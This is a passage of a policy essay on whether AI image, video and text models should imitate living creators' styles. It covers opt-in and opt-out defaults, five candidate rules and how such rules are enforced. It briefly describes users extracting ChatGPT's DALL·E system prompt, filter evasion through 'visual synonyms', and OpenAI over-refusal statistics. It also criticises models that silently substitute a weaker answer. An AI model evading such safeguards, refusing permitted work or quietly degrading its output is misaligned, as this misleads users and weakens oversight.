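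Glaze scored worse than no protection on both measures of style, but this is weak evidence that Glaze helps imitators. Three other tools in the comparison also had higher similarity scores than the unprotected pictures, so the measure may reflect something besides successful imitation. No human judges were involved in the scoring, and a distorted picture can be useless to a client even if it scores as similar to the original. Tang and colleagues also tested only one old model and leave other kinds of image generator to future work. Artists therefore have no good evidence that these tools work against current models, though the tools might still deter a casual imitator who trains on the files without altering them.

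### Can a living artist ask for a block?

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* describes OpenAI's 2025 opt-out for public figures, which lets a famous painter keep their face out of generated pictures. Living artists have no equivalent opt-out for their style.

In principle, artists didn't need an opt-out procedure, because OpenAI's rule was to refuse imitations of living artists without waiting for a request. But its published accounts of the rule describe no way for artists to check whether the system recognises their names, report that it doesn't, or correct a mistake. An obscure illustrator whose name the system doesn't recognise would benefit from a procedure like the one for public figures.

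Artists have no published way to permit imitation, either. Refusal is the default under the rule, as in an opt-in system, but a living illustrator who would be glad to see fans make pictures in her style can't switch it off. Individual artists also have no obvious way to get what Disney got from Google, which blocked Disney's characters after a legal threat.

### Sora 2 and the move towards opt-in

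OpenAI used both opt-out and opt-in rules for Sora 2, a video generator it released with a social app on 30 September 2025. Shortly before the launch, it told studios and talent agencies that Sora would generate their copyrighted characters unless they opted out. It required recognisable public figures to opt in before Sora could depict them. Users could opt in by recording a short video that let the app insert them into generated scenes. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company treated "likeness and copyright distinctly".

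To opt out of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, rights holders had to submit requests about specific characters or videos and couldn't ask for a blanket exclusion, according to *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025). Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out* reported that some agencies said OpenAI had misled them by telling some rights holders that they would have to opt out and others that they would not. The agency WME opted out all its clients at once, but its notice concerned their likenesses, which Sora was already supposed to protect. Cartoon Brew noted that independent artists would have to discover the policy on their own, and reported that the opt-out covered styles as well as characters. If so, Sora gave living artists weaker default protection than OpenAI's image generator did.

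Users were soon making videos with characters from *South Park* and *Rick and Morty*. According to CineD, Warner Bros. Discovery replied that copyright had always been opt-in, so owners don't have to act to prevent unauthorised use. That is a strong argument against copying characters, but it doesn't help an artist who objects only to the imitation of their style.

Within days of the launch, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in *Sora update #1* to give rights holders "more granular control" over characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to forbid their use altogether. He warned that some videos would get past the restrictions. He also said OpenAI would try sharing revenue with rights holders who wanted users to generate their characters, though he gave no rates and expected "trial and error".

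After the announcement, CODA, a Japanese trade body whose members include publishers and animation studios, asked OpenAI on 27 October to stop training on its members' work without permission. CODA argued that Japanese copyright law requires permission in advance, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that records corporate controversies. The argument is easier to defend for videos that closely resemble existing anime than for training, because Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act allows much training without permission.

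In mid-October, copyright lawyer Glenn Pudelka said early signs suggested that rights holders were not opting in, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Sora 2 Copyright Calculations Highlight New Role for Agencies as Risk Whisperers*. They may have objected to the whole idea or been waiting to hear what OpenAI would pay.

Disney became the prominent exception in December. Its licence covered ChatGPT's image generator as well as Sora, according to the press release quoted by 404 Media, and Disney also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. But on 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, which was using a lot of scarce computing power. The Disney deal ended too, and a source told Axios that no money had changed hands (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). Sora became unavailable on 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). In October, The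 Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company planned to bring it back.

Public pressure from powerful rights owners changed Sora's default in less than a week. Sora is much weaker evidence on whether opt-in can support a business, since OpenAI closed the app before the licensed characters had much of a trial. Downloads had fallen 45% by January, but Axios doesn't link the fall to the new controls. OpenAI did benefit from the opt-out period, because Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store while users could still generate famous characters freely, and the later policy change didn't take those early users away.

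### What do creators get for saying yes?

Permission is easiest to arrange for voices. In its 2024 meeting with the Copyright Office, OpenAI described the rules for Voice Engine, a model that could imitate someone from a 15-second recording. The few companies testing it needed the speaker's explicit consent and had to tell listeners that AI had generated the voice. OpenAI was also testing a check in which the speaker read random text aloud to prove that they were present and knew about the use. Style has no equally simple test. An illustrator can prove that she drew a particular picture, but not that a way of drawing belongs to her. If two illustrators have similar styles, one might permit imitation and the other refuse.

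Some musicians have offered their voices on standard terms. In 2023, the singer Grimes invited people to make songs with an AI version of her voice in return for half the royalties. That year, YouTube tested a tool that let a small group of users make short songs in the voices of nine artists who had agreed to it, including Charlie Puth and Sia. These arrangements give creators a say over the use of their names and voices. They suit stars best, because fans already want to hear them, and a share of the royalties is worth little if few people play the song.

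The record-company agreements with Udio and Suno could reach many more musicians. But no one appears to have published a standard rate for paying singers when users request their voice or style, and it is unclear how many musicians have agreed to take part. The public announcements also don't show how the money will be divided, so a label could earn a large settlement while each musician receives very little.

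In 2024, HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per title for a three-year licence that would let an AI company train on their nonfiction books, one of the few published prices for such a licence. Authors could refuse. The fee was for training rather than imitation on request, so it is only a rough guide to what a licence to imitate an author's style might cost. But it is far more than the $81 or so that Chakrabarty and colleagues typically spent on imitating one author, so the author's fee could easily be the largest cost of a licensed imitation.

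Disney's arrangement would be hard for an individual to copy. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal was entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares later) instead of a cash licence fee. A freelance illustrator with rent to pay needs income before the value of OpenAI's shares is known.

Revenue sharing also depends on knowing whom to pay, which is simple when a prompt names one artist. But many prompts name several, and a service would have to decide how much each contributed. If a prompt described a style without naming anyone, the service would pay nobody. Users would have a reason to write such prompts if licensed names cost extra, and the artist could then lose both the fee and the credit. Payments for private use may be small anyway, since Altman noted that people made many Sora videos for tiny audiences.

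### Who does the work under each default?

Opt-out treats silence as permission, even from creators who never knew they had a choice. To refuse, a creator has to learn that a system exists, find every work it might use, prove ownership and repeat the process for other companies. The creator may also have to opt out again when a company changes its controls. Rijo reports that sites using two older Microsoft settings will lose their AI opt-out in early 2027 unless they switch to the new one. An artist who opted out years ago and missed the change could lose the protection without noticing.

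Under an opt-in system, the company must find the right person, explain the use, agree on terms and keep a record. It won't be able to trace some creators, and others will never reply, so it will lose some work that its makers would have agreed to share. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that it could not feasibly obtain enough data for advanced models through partnerships. That is probably true of training on the scale it had in mind, but OpenAI also has a financial interest in the claim because it would have to pay for the data.

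Asking permission is much more practical for imitation on request than for training. Training may involve billions of works by millions of people, but a request for a named style usually identifies the person whose permission matters. A company could refuse requests that name an artist until that artist agreed, and still train on whatever the law allowed. It would need a reliable way to verify artists' identities and a list of those who had agreed. This wouldn't cover requests that describe a style without naming the artist or that use reference images, but it would be far easier than asking everyone whose work is in the training data.

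Governments are still deciding whether creators should have to opt in to AI training or opt out of it. VicNews' *Opt in to opt out?* (2026) reported that the Australian union MEAA criticised its government in October 2026, after a leaked proposal suggested that creators might have to opt out. Large rights holders can manage under either system, because an agency or record label can send hundreds of letters and negotiate a price for the work it doesn't withhold. The default matters most to people who work alone, since many of them will never fill in a form. AI companies could then use their work under an opt-out system but not under an opt-in one, and these creators wouldn't be paid in either case.

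## What should a model do when asked to imitate a living creator?

Copyright rarely requires a model to refuse a request to imitate a named creator's style, and creators have few ways to block such requests themselves, so what the model should do mostly depends on the rule an AI company chooses. At least five rules are plausible, and they differ in whose wishes count and how much information the model needs before it responds.

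### Five possible rules

Under a *no-copying rule*, a model imitates anyone on request unless the output would copy protected parts of a particular work. The best argument for this rule is that artists have always used each other's styles and have made a great deal of good work that way. The philosopher Silk (2025) comes close to this position, warning against objections to AI art that end up "overexpanding copyright or suppressing artistic expression". Silk also doubts that art would be worse off if fewer people made a living from it and more made it for themselves. The University of Cape Town's *Generative AI, Authorship, and the Dialectics of Imitation* (2026) describes a similar defence from Mauricio Bustos, a Chilean producer who used AI to make a song in the style of the reggaeton star Bad Bunny. Bustos argues that people no longer need a record label, expensive equipment or a good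 singing voice to make professional-sounding music. That is a good reason to let people make reggaeton with AI, but it doesn't explain why the song has to sound like Bad Bunny.

A *name rule* makes the model refuse whenever a prompt names a living creator. Mind Matters (2022) reported Greg Rutkowski's similar view that image generators should exclude artists' names. OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists is the closest existing version. A name rule protects an illustrator who has no lawyer, has never heard of an opt-out form and doesn't know that anyone is imitating her. It also applies whatever reason the user gives, so lying about the reason doesn't help the user get around it.

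Under an *objection rule*, the model refuses to imitate a creator only if that creator has objected. OpenAI's opt-out list for public figures already works this way for faces, and the same approach could apply to style. Creators disagree about imitation. Grimes invites people to use her voice, while Rutkowski objects to people using his name, so a rule that treats them alike goes against the wishes of one of them. The drawback of an objection rule is that it treats creators who have said nothing as if they had given permission.

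Under a *consent rule*, the model imitates only creators who have agreed. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that checks for consent each time a user makes a request. One program identifies the people and works the prompt refers to. A second looks them up in a registry of permissions, and the system generates output only if the request meets everyone's conditions. The system treats anyone missing from the registry as having refused.

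Hutiri and colleagues give the example of a request for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice. Grimes allows her voice on users' own songs but not on other people's, so the system declines and suggests a request she would accept. The advantage is that artists can set conditions on their permission. A singer could allow private use and forbid advertising, or agree for a year and then change her mind. The researchers work for Sony AI, whose parent company also owns a major record label, so the proposal suits their employer. They acknowledge that famous artists would probably earn most of the money, and that many artists would refuse AI use on any terms. Sam Altman has shown some interest in the idea, and The Decoder's *Paying artists for AI art would be 'cool'* quotes him on a possible system in which artists opt in and share the revenue.

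Under a *purpose rule*, the answer depends on what the imitation is for and how it is likely to affect the creator. Adobe is the clearest supporter, because it backs the CREATOR Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026. The bill would let visual artists sue people who intentionally use AI to imitate their distinctive style for commercial gain. Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* (2026) distinguishes inspiration from impersonation, and says that the bill leaves parody and fan work alone. Its example is Fabiola Lara, a Philadelphia illustrator. An AI company generated imitations of her work without asking her, then showed them to her to demonstrate its technology. A purpose rule would prevent this use but still let fans imitate Lara's style on birthday cards.

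Adobe has a commercial interest here too. When Adobe proposed an earlier version of the law, Fortune (2023) reported the company's claim that Firefly was not especially prone to imitating styles, and that the law's main target would be tools trained on the open web. Firefly doesn't follow a purpose rule, since its filter blocks artists' names whether the request is for homework or advertising.

U.S. Congress' *CREATOR Act* (2026) would also require very little of chatbot providers. The provider of a general-purpose system would be liable for supplying it only if the provider both set the system up to imitate a specific artist and expressly advertised this. A company whose model considered the user's purpose would be doing more than the bill requires.

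### Consent and fair return for labour

The philosopher Goetze makes the most developed moral case against AI imitation in *AI Art is Theft* (2024). Goetze starts from John Locke's argument that people own themselves and therefore their labour, so they own what they make by working on materials that anyone is free to use. On this view, artists own their pictures, and a company that takes them to build a model is like a baker who steals a farmer's grain to make a cake. The baker did some work too, but had no right to the grain.

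Goetze thinks that anyone who uses shared work in a way its maker could not have expected needs explicit permission. Human artists learn from each other's pictures without asking, but Goetze argues that this is different because artists share their work expecting other people to learn from it, whereas until recently most of them didn't know that companies were collecting it to train models. Similarly, people who post personal details on Facebook to find old friends have not agreed to let advertisers use those details.

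This is a good argument about training, Goetze's main subject, but a much weaker guide to individual requests. If training on Rutkowski's paintings was theft, it was theft whether a user later types his name or asks for "an epic fantasy dragon", and refusing the request that names him doesn't return what was taken.

The argument from labour has another problem when applied to style. Goetze lists "artistic processes and principles" among the building blocks that no one person can own. A style is largely a collection of such processes, so Locke's argument gives Rutkowski a strong claim to his paintings but a doubtful one to dramatic light and thick brushwork. He may have spent years learning to combine them, but hard work alone doesn't usually give someone the right to stop others from doing the same.

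Creators' wishes can still matter even if they don't own their styles. Karla Ortiz, one of the artists suing Stability AI, said of the art used in training, "It feels like my identity." At TED in April 2025, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr showed a talk that ChatGPT had written in her style and said she had not consented to it. According to The Singju Post's transcript, the interviewer later asked OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, about this. He replied that the company's image generator refused to imitate living artists, but did not explain why ChatGPT would imitate a living writer.

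An objection like Cadwalladr's is a reason for a model to hold back, but not always a decisive one. Novelists can't forbid reviews they dislike, and politicians can't forbid unflattering cartoons. If creators could veto every imitation, they could also block parodies that mock them.

### Deception, learning and parody

Goetze treats style theft as a kind of plagiarism, in which the imitator takes credit for a style that someone else developed. On this view, a user who posts an imitation as their own original style wrongs the artist, but one who openly calls it a homage does not, or at least not in the same way.

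The opposite deception is to let people think the creator made the imitation. *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (UK Parliament, 2026), a House of Lords report, cites an AI project that copied the vocal style of the Welsh rock band Holding Absence. The project collected millions of Spotify streams within months, some from listeners who believed they were hearing the band. Imitation can also damage a reputation. Sarah Andersen, a cartoonist and another of the artists suing Stability AI, once had to explain to angry readers that trolls had edited racist messages into her comics. Goetze worries that better imitations would make such harassment easier to carry out on a large scale, and paying Andersen a licence fee would not solve that problem.

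The argument against deception is the easiest of these to turn into a rule, because few people defend deception and the rule does not require deciding who owns a style. But a model usually finishes its work before the user writes the caption, so it often cannot tell whether the user will present the imitation as the creator's own work.

The freedom to learn by imitation is a strong argument for some kinds of help, but a much weaker one for producing a finished book cover. Techdirt's *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal* notes that aspiring artists still copy great paintings as an exercise. But a student copying a Vermeer learns by mixing the colours and getting them wrong, and would miss this by generating the image instead. The writer Austin Kleon, whom Goetze quotes, advises artists to steal "the thinking behind the style" rather than the style itself. A model can help with this by explaining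 how a novelist builds a long sentence, writing a short example and commenting on the student's attempt.

Parody depends on recognisable imitation, and its target is the person least likely to give permission. A U.S. congressional bill exempts parody or satire that comments on the artist or the artist's style, unless someone sells the imitation and means to mislead buyers about its source. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of parody, which includes a picture that uses a children's illustrator's style to make fun of a tax office. Futurism reports that the law professor James Grimmelmann called the bill "very intent focused" but was concerned that it had no fair use exception. A model can allow more than the bill does, because jokes like the tax office picture rarely mislead anyone or replace a commission.

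### Does scale make a difference?

Defenders of AI often compare a model to an art student, but many critics reply that no student works at a model's scale. Adobe argues that AI can automate imitation at a speed and scale unlike traditional artistic influence. In the UK Parliament report, the Lords committee doesn't accept that copying works for training counts as "learning". Goetze points out that a human artist draws on a few works at a time and produces new ones slowly, while image generators can harm other artists by "suffocating the competition".

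Scale affects how much harm imitation can do. A thousand students copying Rutkowski would hardly affect his income, but a service that produces a convincing imitation in seconds might. Scale also increases the benefits, since the same service gives many people who can't paint pictures they enjoy. Scale doesn't make a harmless request wrong, but a company sets its policy for millions of people at once and should judge that policy by its total effects.

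The quantity in a single request matters too. Discussing privacy, thezvi wrote that he wouldn't mind a person spending 30 seconds to find some of his details, but would mind a script doing it at scale. A model could treat imitation the same way. One pastiche of a columnist is usually harmless, but a request for 500 columns suggests someone intends to fill a website with them.

### What if 1,000 people sent the same request?

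In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues suggest that when Claude is uncertain, it should imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them, because its decisions work more like policies than individual choices. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer. Others are acceptable even if most users have bad intentions, because they could do little harm.

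Suppose that 1,000 people ask an image generator for a dragon in Rutkowski's style. Most probably want a picture for a game or a phone background, but ten would otherwise have commissioned him. If the model refuses, perhaps eight of those ten will settle for a generic AI dragon. Rutkowski then gains two commissions, and 990 people who were never going to pay him don't get the picture they wanted. These numbers are invented, and existing studies can't supply real ones. Two commissions could still be worth more to Rutkowski than the pictures were to everyone else, so settling the matter would require better evidence.

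Askell and colleagues also list factors that affect how seriously Claude should take a possible harm. Several favour helping here, because the harm is mostly financial, it usually requires the user to sell or publish the picture, and people can get similar imitations elsewhere. That last factor is somewhat suspect, because if every company relied on it, no company would hold back. The list also includes consent, but its example is a user who accepts a risk to themselves, whereas the person at risk from imitation is the artist, who isn't in the conversation.

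The exercise gives a clearer answer when the request includes a purpose. If 1,000 people ask for prints that they can sell as an illustrator's own work, nearly all of them plan to do that, and the model should decline.

### Eight requests

The table applies the five rules to eight requests. "Yes" means the model produces the imitation. The answers apply when the creator has neither objected nor given permission in advance, and the output doesn't copy a particular work.

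| Request | No-copying rule | Name rule | Objection rule | Consent rule | Purpose rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student wants a paragraph in a living novelist's style to study | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A comedian wants a parody of a living novelist | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A publisher wants a cover in an illustrator's style instead of hiring her | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| A parent wants a family photo in a studio's style | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
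| An illustrator wants a picture in her own style | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if she can prove who she is | Yes |
| A user uploads someone's picture, without a name, and wants another like it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the system recognises whose it is | Depends on the use |
| A fan wants a picture in the style of an artist who died last month | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless the heirs agree | Yes |
| A seller wants 500 pictures to sell under an illustrator's name | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

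None of these requests gets the same answer under all five rules. The no-copying and objection rules allow the seller's 500 pictures, which is hard to defend. A company using either rule would need a separate one against fraud. The name and consent rules block the seller, but also the student and the comedian. Only the purpose rule allows the student's and the comedian's requests while refusing the publisher's and the seller's.

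The book cover is the hardest of the eight cases. A publisher who admits to avoiding an illustrator's fee is replacing the illustrator with a model, which is what artists fear most. But a self-published author with no budget might make the same request, and she was never going to hire anyone. Her cover could still lead readers to think the illustrator had worked on the book. On the other hand, design studios have long had their own staff imitate freelancers, so refusing holds users to a higher standard than the industry's. A good compromise is for the model to help with the cover but tell the user that it won't closely imitate the illustrator.

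The name rule seems hardest to justify when an illustrator asks for her own style. She may want help with a tedious background, and the model refuses even though she is the person the rule is meant to protect. The model can't easily check who she is, but it doesn't need to be certain. If an impostor wants one picture for private use, the lie makes little difference. Askell and colleagues also point out that people who give false context to get help take on part of the responsibility for any resulting harm.

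Uploaded pictures complicate every rule. thezvi quotes an exception in OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec under which the model should assume users have the rights to whatever they supply. This makes sense for translating or summarising a document, but if an image generator assumed the same, a user could upload an illustrator's whole portfolio and ask for more pictures like it. Hutiri and colleagues also require no further permission for a user's own photo or song, so their system would have to work out whether the upload was the user's own. A visible signature would help, but many pictures don't have one.

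The purpose rule fits the moral arguments best, but most people don't say what a picture is for, and those with bad intentions can lie. A model that followed the rule would grant most named-style requests, including some that take work away from artists. A company could reduce the problem by adding an objection list for finished pictures and songs, with exceptions for study, criticism and parody. Rutkowski could then block most requests for paintings in his style, but not requests for caricatures of them. The list would not protect artists who didn't know about it.

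### Living or dead, individual or studio

OpenAI's image rule has depended partly on whether an artist is alive. Refusing to imitate living artists but not dead ones helps protect commissions, but it makes much less sense as protection against deception. False attribution may be even more harmful after death, because a dead singer can't deny having made a recording.

A rule that protects only living artists also stops protecting them at a bad time. In October 2022, days after the South Korean comic artist Kim Jung Gi died, a developer released a model trained on his drawings and called it a homage. Many of Kim's admirers thought it was disrespectful. Under such a rule, requests for his style would have become acceptable on the day he died, when his family had the least time to think about it. The CREATOR Act would avoid this sudden change. Its protection would last for the artist's life and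 another ten years, and heirs could renew it for up to 50 years after the death, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. A model could follow a simpler version and apply the same caution for a few years after an artist dies. The model's rules against passing work off as someone else's should have no time limit.

The distinction between individuals and studios is harder to defend. At TED, Altman listed a studio, an art movement and a "vibe" together as things the image generator would imitate. But a studio, unlike a movement such as Impressionism, has employees, and its style may come from living artists, as Ghibli's largely came from Hayao Miyazaki.

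Loss of control affects studios as well. The Dieline's *How The CREATOR Act Does and Doesn't Protect Creators From AI Theft* describes a picture of a crying woman in handcuffs with an immigration agent, which the White House posted during the Ghibli trend without the studio's authorisation. If the picture mocked a real person's arrest, a model would have good reason to hesitate over it in any style, but the borrowed style made it worse by associating the studio with the message.

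The best argument for treating studios differently from individual creators is that many studios are powerful companies. Futurism asks whether a right to style would let a company like Disney claim almost anything as its own. This worry about a law is reasonable, and it also applies to a model's rule, since a large studio could try to keep independent animators out of whole genres. But it doesn't justify ignoring a two-person studio whose work is as distinctive as any painter's. A better test is whether the public associates the style with one or a few identifiable people. By that test, Ghibli should get roughly the same treatment as Miyazaki. A rule based on the purpose of the request would still allow a parent's family photo in Ghibli's style, but not an advertiser's fake Ghibli film.

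### How should the model respond?

A model that shouldn't produce the requested imitation can respond in several ways. A plain refusal is honest if the user can tell what the problem is. In a passage of its 2024 Model Spec that thezvi quotes, OpenAI wrote that an ideal refusal would cite the exact rule, but worried that this could seem preachy. The company was training its model to say "can't" with little detail, and admitted that it was "not thrilled" with this. Firefly's vague warnings show the drawback of giving little detail, because users have to guess what to reword.

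Askell and colleagues want Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines. It has to make clear that it isn't helping, or is helping with only part of the task, but it doesn't have to give its reasons. They also don't want it to lecture people or assume bad intentions without cause. For the book cover, the model need only say in one sentence that it won't closely imitate this illustrator for a commercial cover but can design something else with a similar mood.

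Replacing the creator's name with a description is often the most useful alternative, but the model has to tell the user. DALL·E 3 and Udio both replaced artists' names, and a user who doesn't notice may think the system tried to imitate the artist and did it badly. Askell and colleagues object to a model that "helps with a watered-down version of the task without telling the user why", and to one that deliberately gives a worse answer while implying that it is doing its best. A model that replaces a name without telling the user does the first and can easily do the second.

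A detailed description of an illustrator's style can produce almost as close an imitation as her name would. To avoid close imitation, a model should take a few general elements, such as muted colours and large empty skies, and combine them with the user's own ideas.

A label is most useful when the model produces an imitation. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, reports that some wanted labels on AI-generated images on social media. But a label that includes the artist's name can add to the problem Rutkowski found when he searched for his own work. The file could be labeled only as AI-generated, while the model tells the user whose style it followed and asks them not to present the picture as that artist's work. Users can remove the label, so it mainly helps prevent honest mistakes.

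The model can also ask what the picture is for. The queer artists often distinguished between people who use AI for themselves and people who use it to make money, and a single question could separate the two. *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) similarly recommends "visible intent checks" in tools that guide beginners. But questioning every fan who wants a dragon would be tiresome, and users would soon learn which answer to give, so the model should ask only when the answer would change what it does. It can draw a dragon for someone's Saturday game without asking, but if someone wants "a cover in her style", it could reasonably ask first whether the book is for sale.

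## How can the rule be written and built into a model?

A company that has decided when its model may imitate living creators still has to write a rule that the model can apply. OpenAI has a good test for the rules in its Model Spec. One reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rule. "Don't imitate living artists" fails this test because people disagree about who counts as an artist and a model may not know who is alive.

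### What the written rule has to settle

The rule must define "creator". Painters and novelists clearly count, but users also name photographers, architects and designers, and some prompts name no person. The prompts in *No Longer Trending on Artstation* include "Pixar style" and "Banana Fish anime style". *Banana Fish* is an anime series based on a manga by Akimi Yoshida, so the user might want her drawing, the animators' version of it, or both. A company could define a creator as anyone who has published work in any medium. Fame would be a poor test, because obscure creators already have the least protection.

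The word "living" is hard to apply because a model's training data stops at a fixed date and may not include recent deaths. A model that treats a recently dead artist as living is only a little too cautious. Treating a living artist as dead does more harm, so the model should treat a creator as living unless it has a reliable date of death. Dates of death should be kept in a list outside the model, along with creators' objections and permissions, because staff can correct a list in minutes and retraining a model takes much longer.

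Names can be ambiguous. Steve McQueen is the name of a living British artist and film director, and also of an American actor who died in 1980. Someone who wants a picture of "Steve McQueen on a motorcycle" isn't asking for anyone's artistic style. The rule should depend on what the user wants from the name, which would also prevent Firefly's mistake with typefaces. It should cover a creator's name in any spelling or script, including Hayao Miyazaki's in Japanese characters. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), which counted 1.2 million references to Greg Rutkowski in image prompts, misspells his name as "Rutokowski", which a filter that matched only the correct spelling would miss.

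Groups need their own rule because one member of a duo may die decades before the other. The simplest rule is to treat a group as living while any of its main members is alive.

An uploaded picture can identify a creator as surely as a name can. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* suggests that a user who supplies a copyrighted picture might take on the legal liability, because the model then works more like a tool for transferring style. This might help the company in court without helping the illustrator. A company could let users crop or brighten any picture they upload, but treat "make ten more like this" as a named-style request if the user or a signature identifies the creator.

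The rule also has to list its exceptions, such as study and parody, and specify who can turn it off. OpenAI's Model Spec separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. A default that any user could override would do little to protect creators, but a hard rule would stop an illustrator's own publisher from building a tool that draws in her style with her permission. The company that makes the model could avoid both problems by letting a developer turn off the rule for a particular creator after proving that the creator consents.

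### The DALL·E 3 instruction

OpenAI wrote such a rule in its 2023 instruction to ChatGPT on using DALL·E 3. The wording comes from users who got ChatGPT to repeat its instructions. Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, credits Dustin Miller with sharing the full text and links to his own extraction of it. Willison had already posted the clause on artists on 7 October, four days after the date on the system card, and The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* prints the same clause. A language model can invent instructions when asked for them, but it is unlikely to invent the same ones for different people.

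The clause barred the styles of artists who had worked in the past 100 years, such as Picasso and Kahlo, but let ChatGPT name earlier artists, such as Van Gogh and Klimt. ChatGPT had to replace a more recent artist's name with "three adjectives that capture key aspects of the style", add an artistic movement or era, and mention the artist's main medium. A request for Kahlo might become a request for a vivid, symbolic, dreamlike oil painting with links to Surrealism.

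By July 2024 the cut-off was a fixed year. *Exploring the DALL-E Tool Guidelines Provided by ChatGPT* (tykimos, 2024) records a version that barred the styles of artists, "creative professionals or studios" whose latest work came after 1912. Goya had replaced Klimt among the permitted examples, which fits the cut-off because Klimt was still painting in 1918. This version allowed names only if the latest work came before 1912, which left unclear how to treat an artist whose last work dated from 1912.

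The cut-off was a clever way to avoid checking which artists were alive. Nobody alive today stopped working a century ago, so it covered every living artist. Examples on both sides of the line made the rule easier to apply, and ChatGPT had something useful to do instead of refusing. Under other parts of the text, ChatGPT had to translate requests into English and recognise misspelled names of people, such as "Barake Obema". It left a name alone if the name would appear only as lettering in the picture, so a user could still design a poster with an artist's name on it.

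However, the cut-off also kept many dead artists' names off limits, in Kahlo's case for decades to come. The clause had no exceptions for parody or for artists who wanted help with their own style.

Another part of the text contradicted it. If a user named any creative professional or studio, ChatGPT had to substitute "a description of their style", but the next sentence forbade any reference to the artist's or studio's style. Read literally, "any creative professional" also included Van Gogh, whom the main clause allowed. The text didn't establish which sentence took priority. This passage and the 2024 version both covered studios, so OpenAI reversed its earlier approach when it permitted studio styles in 2025.

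Keeping the policy secret was also a mistake. If a user asked, ChatGPT was supposed to say "I can't reference this artist" without mentioning the policy, so users could not find out what was prohibited or tell whether a refusal was intentional. OpenAI now says it publishes the Model Spec partly because a public text helps people judge whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

### Where the rule can act

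A company can apply the rule in the chat model, in a prompt filter, in a step that rewrites the prompt, in the image generator, or in a check on the finished picture. The chat model has the most context. The conversation can show that a user who wants a paragraph in Rooney's style is preparing for an exam, and the model can identify "the man who made *Spirited Away*" as Miyazaki.

A prompt filter is faster but easier to get around. During tests of DALL·E 3, people avoided filters with what OpenAI called "visual synonyms", such as "red liquid" for blood. Describing an artist's brushwork instead of naming the artist works in much the same way. OpenAI didn't publish results for its filter on artists' names, but it did for public figures. With an early version of DALL·E 3, 2.5% of the images from 500 artificial prompts for public figures showed one, and with the launch safeguards none did. Of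 500 prompts from real users likely to produce public figures, only 0.7% did, but ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the prompts and the image system another 29.0%. Artists' styles are probably harder to control, because a program can recognise a famous face more reliably than a way of painting.

Prompt rewriting removes a name but can leave enough description for the model to reproduce what the name referred to. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 copyrighted characters. GPT-4 rewrote the prompts under the extracted DALL·E instructions, and an open image generator, Playground v2.5, made images from the results. An AI judge recognised about 30 of the 50 characters when the prompts contained their names and about 14 after rewriting. The rewritten prompt for Mario still described an Italian man with a bushy moustache, a red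 cap and blue overalls, and even "videogame, plumber" was enough to produce him.

He and colleagues did much better by adding a *negative prompt*, a list of things the generator should avoid. When the list included the character's name and its most telling keywords, the number fell to about four. The pictures matched the general request, such as a cartoon mouse, about as well as before. But the method only works if the system has already identified the character to avoid, and the researchers assumed that it had.

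These results may not carry over to styles, which lack anything as distinctive as Mario's cap. A negative prompt with an artist's name would also do little in newer generators that barely respond to such names. Rewriting a prompt can also have side effects. OpenAI found that adding "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park changed the blurred background as well as the man. Replacing Kahlo's name with "Mexican folk art" could change what a picture shows, when the user wanted only her way of painting.

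A company can also steer the generator while it makes a picture. When a DALL·E 3 classifier detected sexual content that the user had not requested, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to push the new picture away from such content. In principle, a classifier for an artist's style could do the same, and the user would get a different picture instead of an error message.

An output check can catch imitation when a user describes a style or uploads a picture instead of naming the artist, because it doesn't depend on the words in the prompt. But it needs several works by each protected artist for comparison. *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) defines a style as a set of elements that recur across an artist's works, so its detection tool examines sets of images. One generated picture offers much less evidence.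 Training the check is also difficult, because labelling images by their prompts would fail. A prompt that names Miró may produce nothing like a Miró. OpenAI first labelled images this way for its sexual-content classifier, then found that prompts flagged as unsafe often gave harmless pictures.

### What another layer costs

OpenAI's tests of 4o image generation in March 2025 show what can happen when a company adds chat refusals to its other filters. OpenAI built one automated test from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get past the safeguards. It also used artificial conversations and prompts based on real-world use. It ran each test once with only the filters on prompts and pictures, and once with the chat model also free to refuse. In the table, higher numbers are better.

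| Source of the test prompts | Avoided unsafe output: filters only | Avoided unsafe output: with chat refusals | Avoided over-refusal: filters only | Avoided over-refusal: with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Artificial conversations | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

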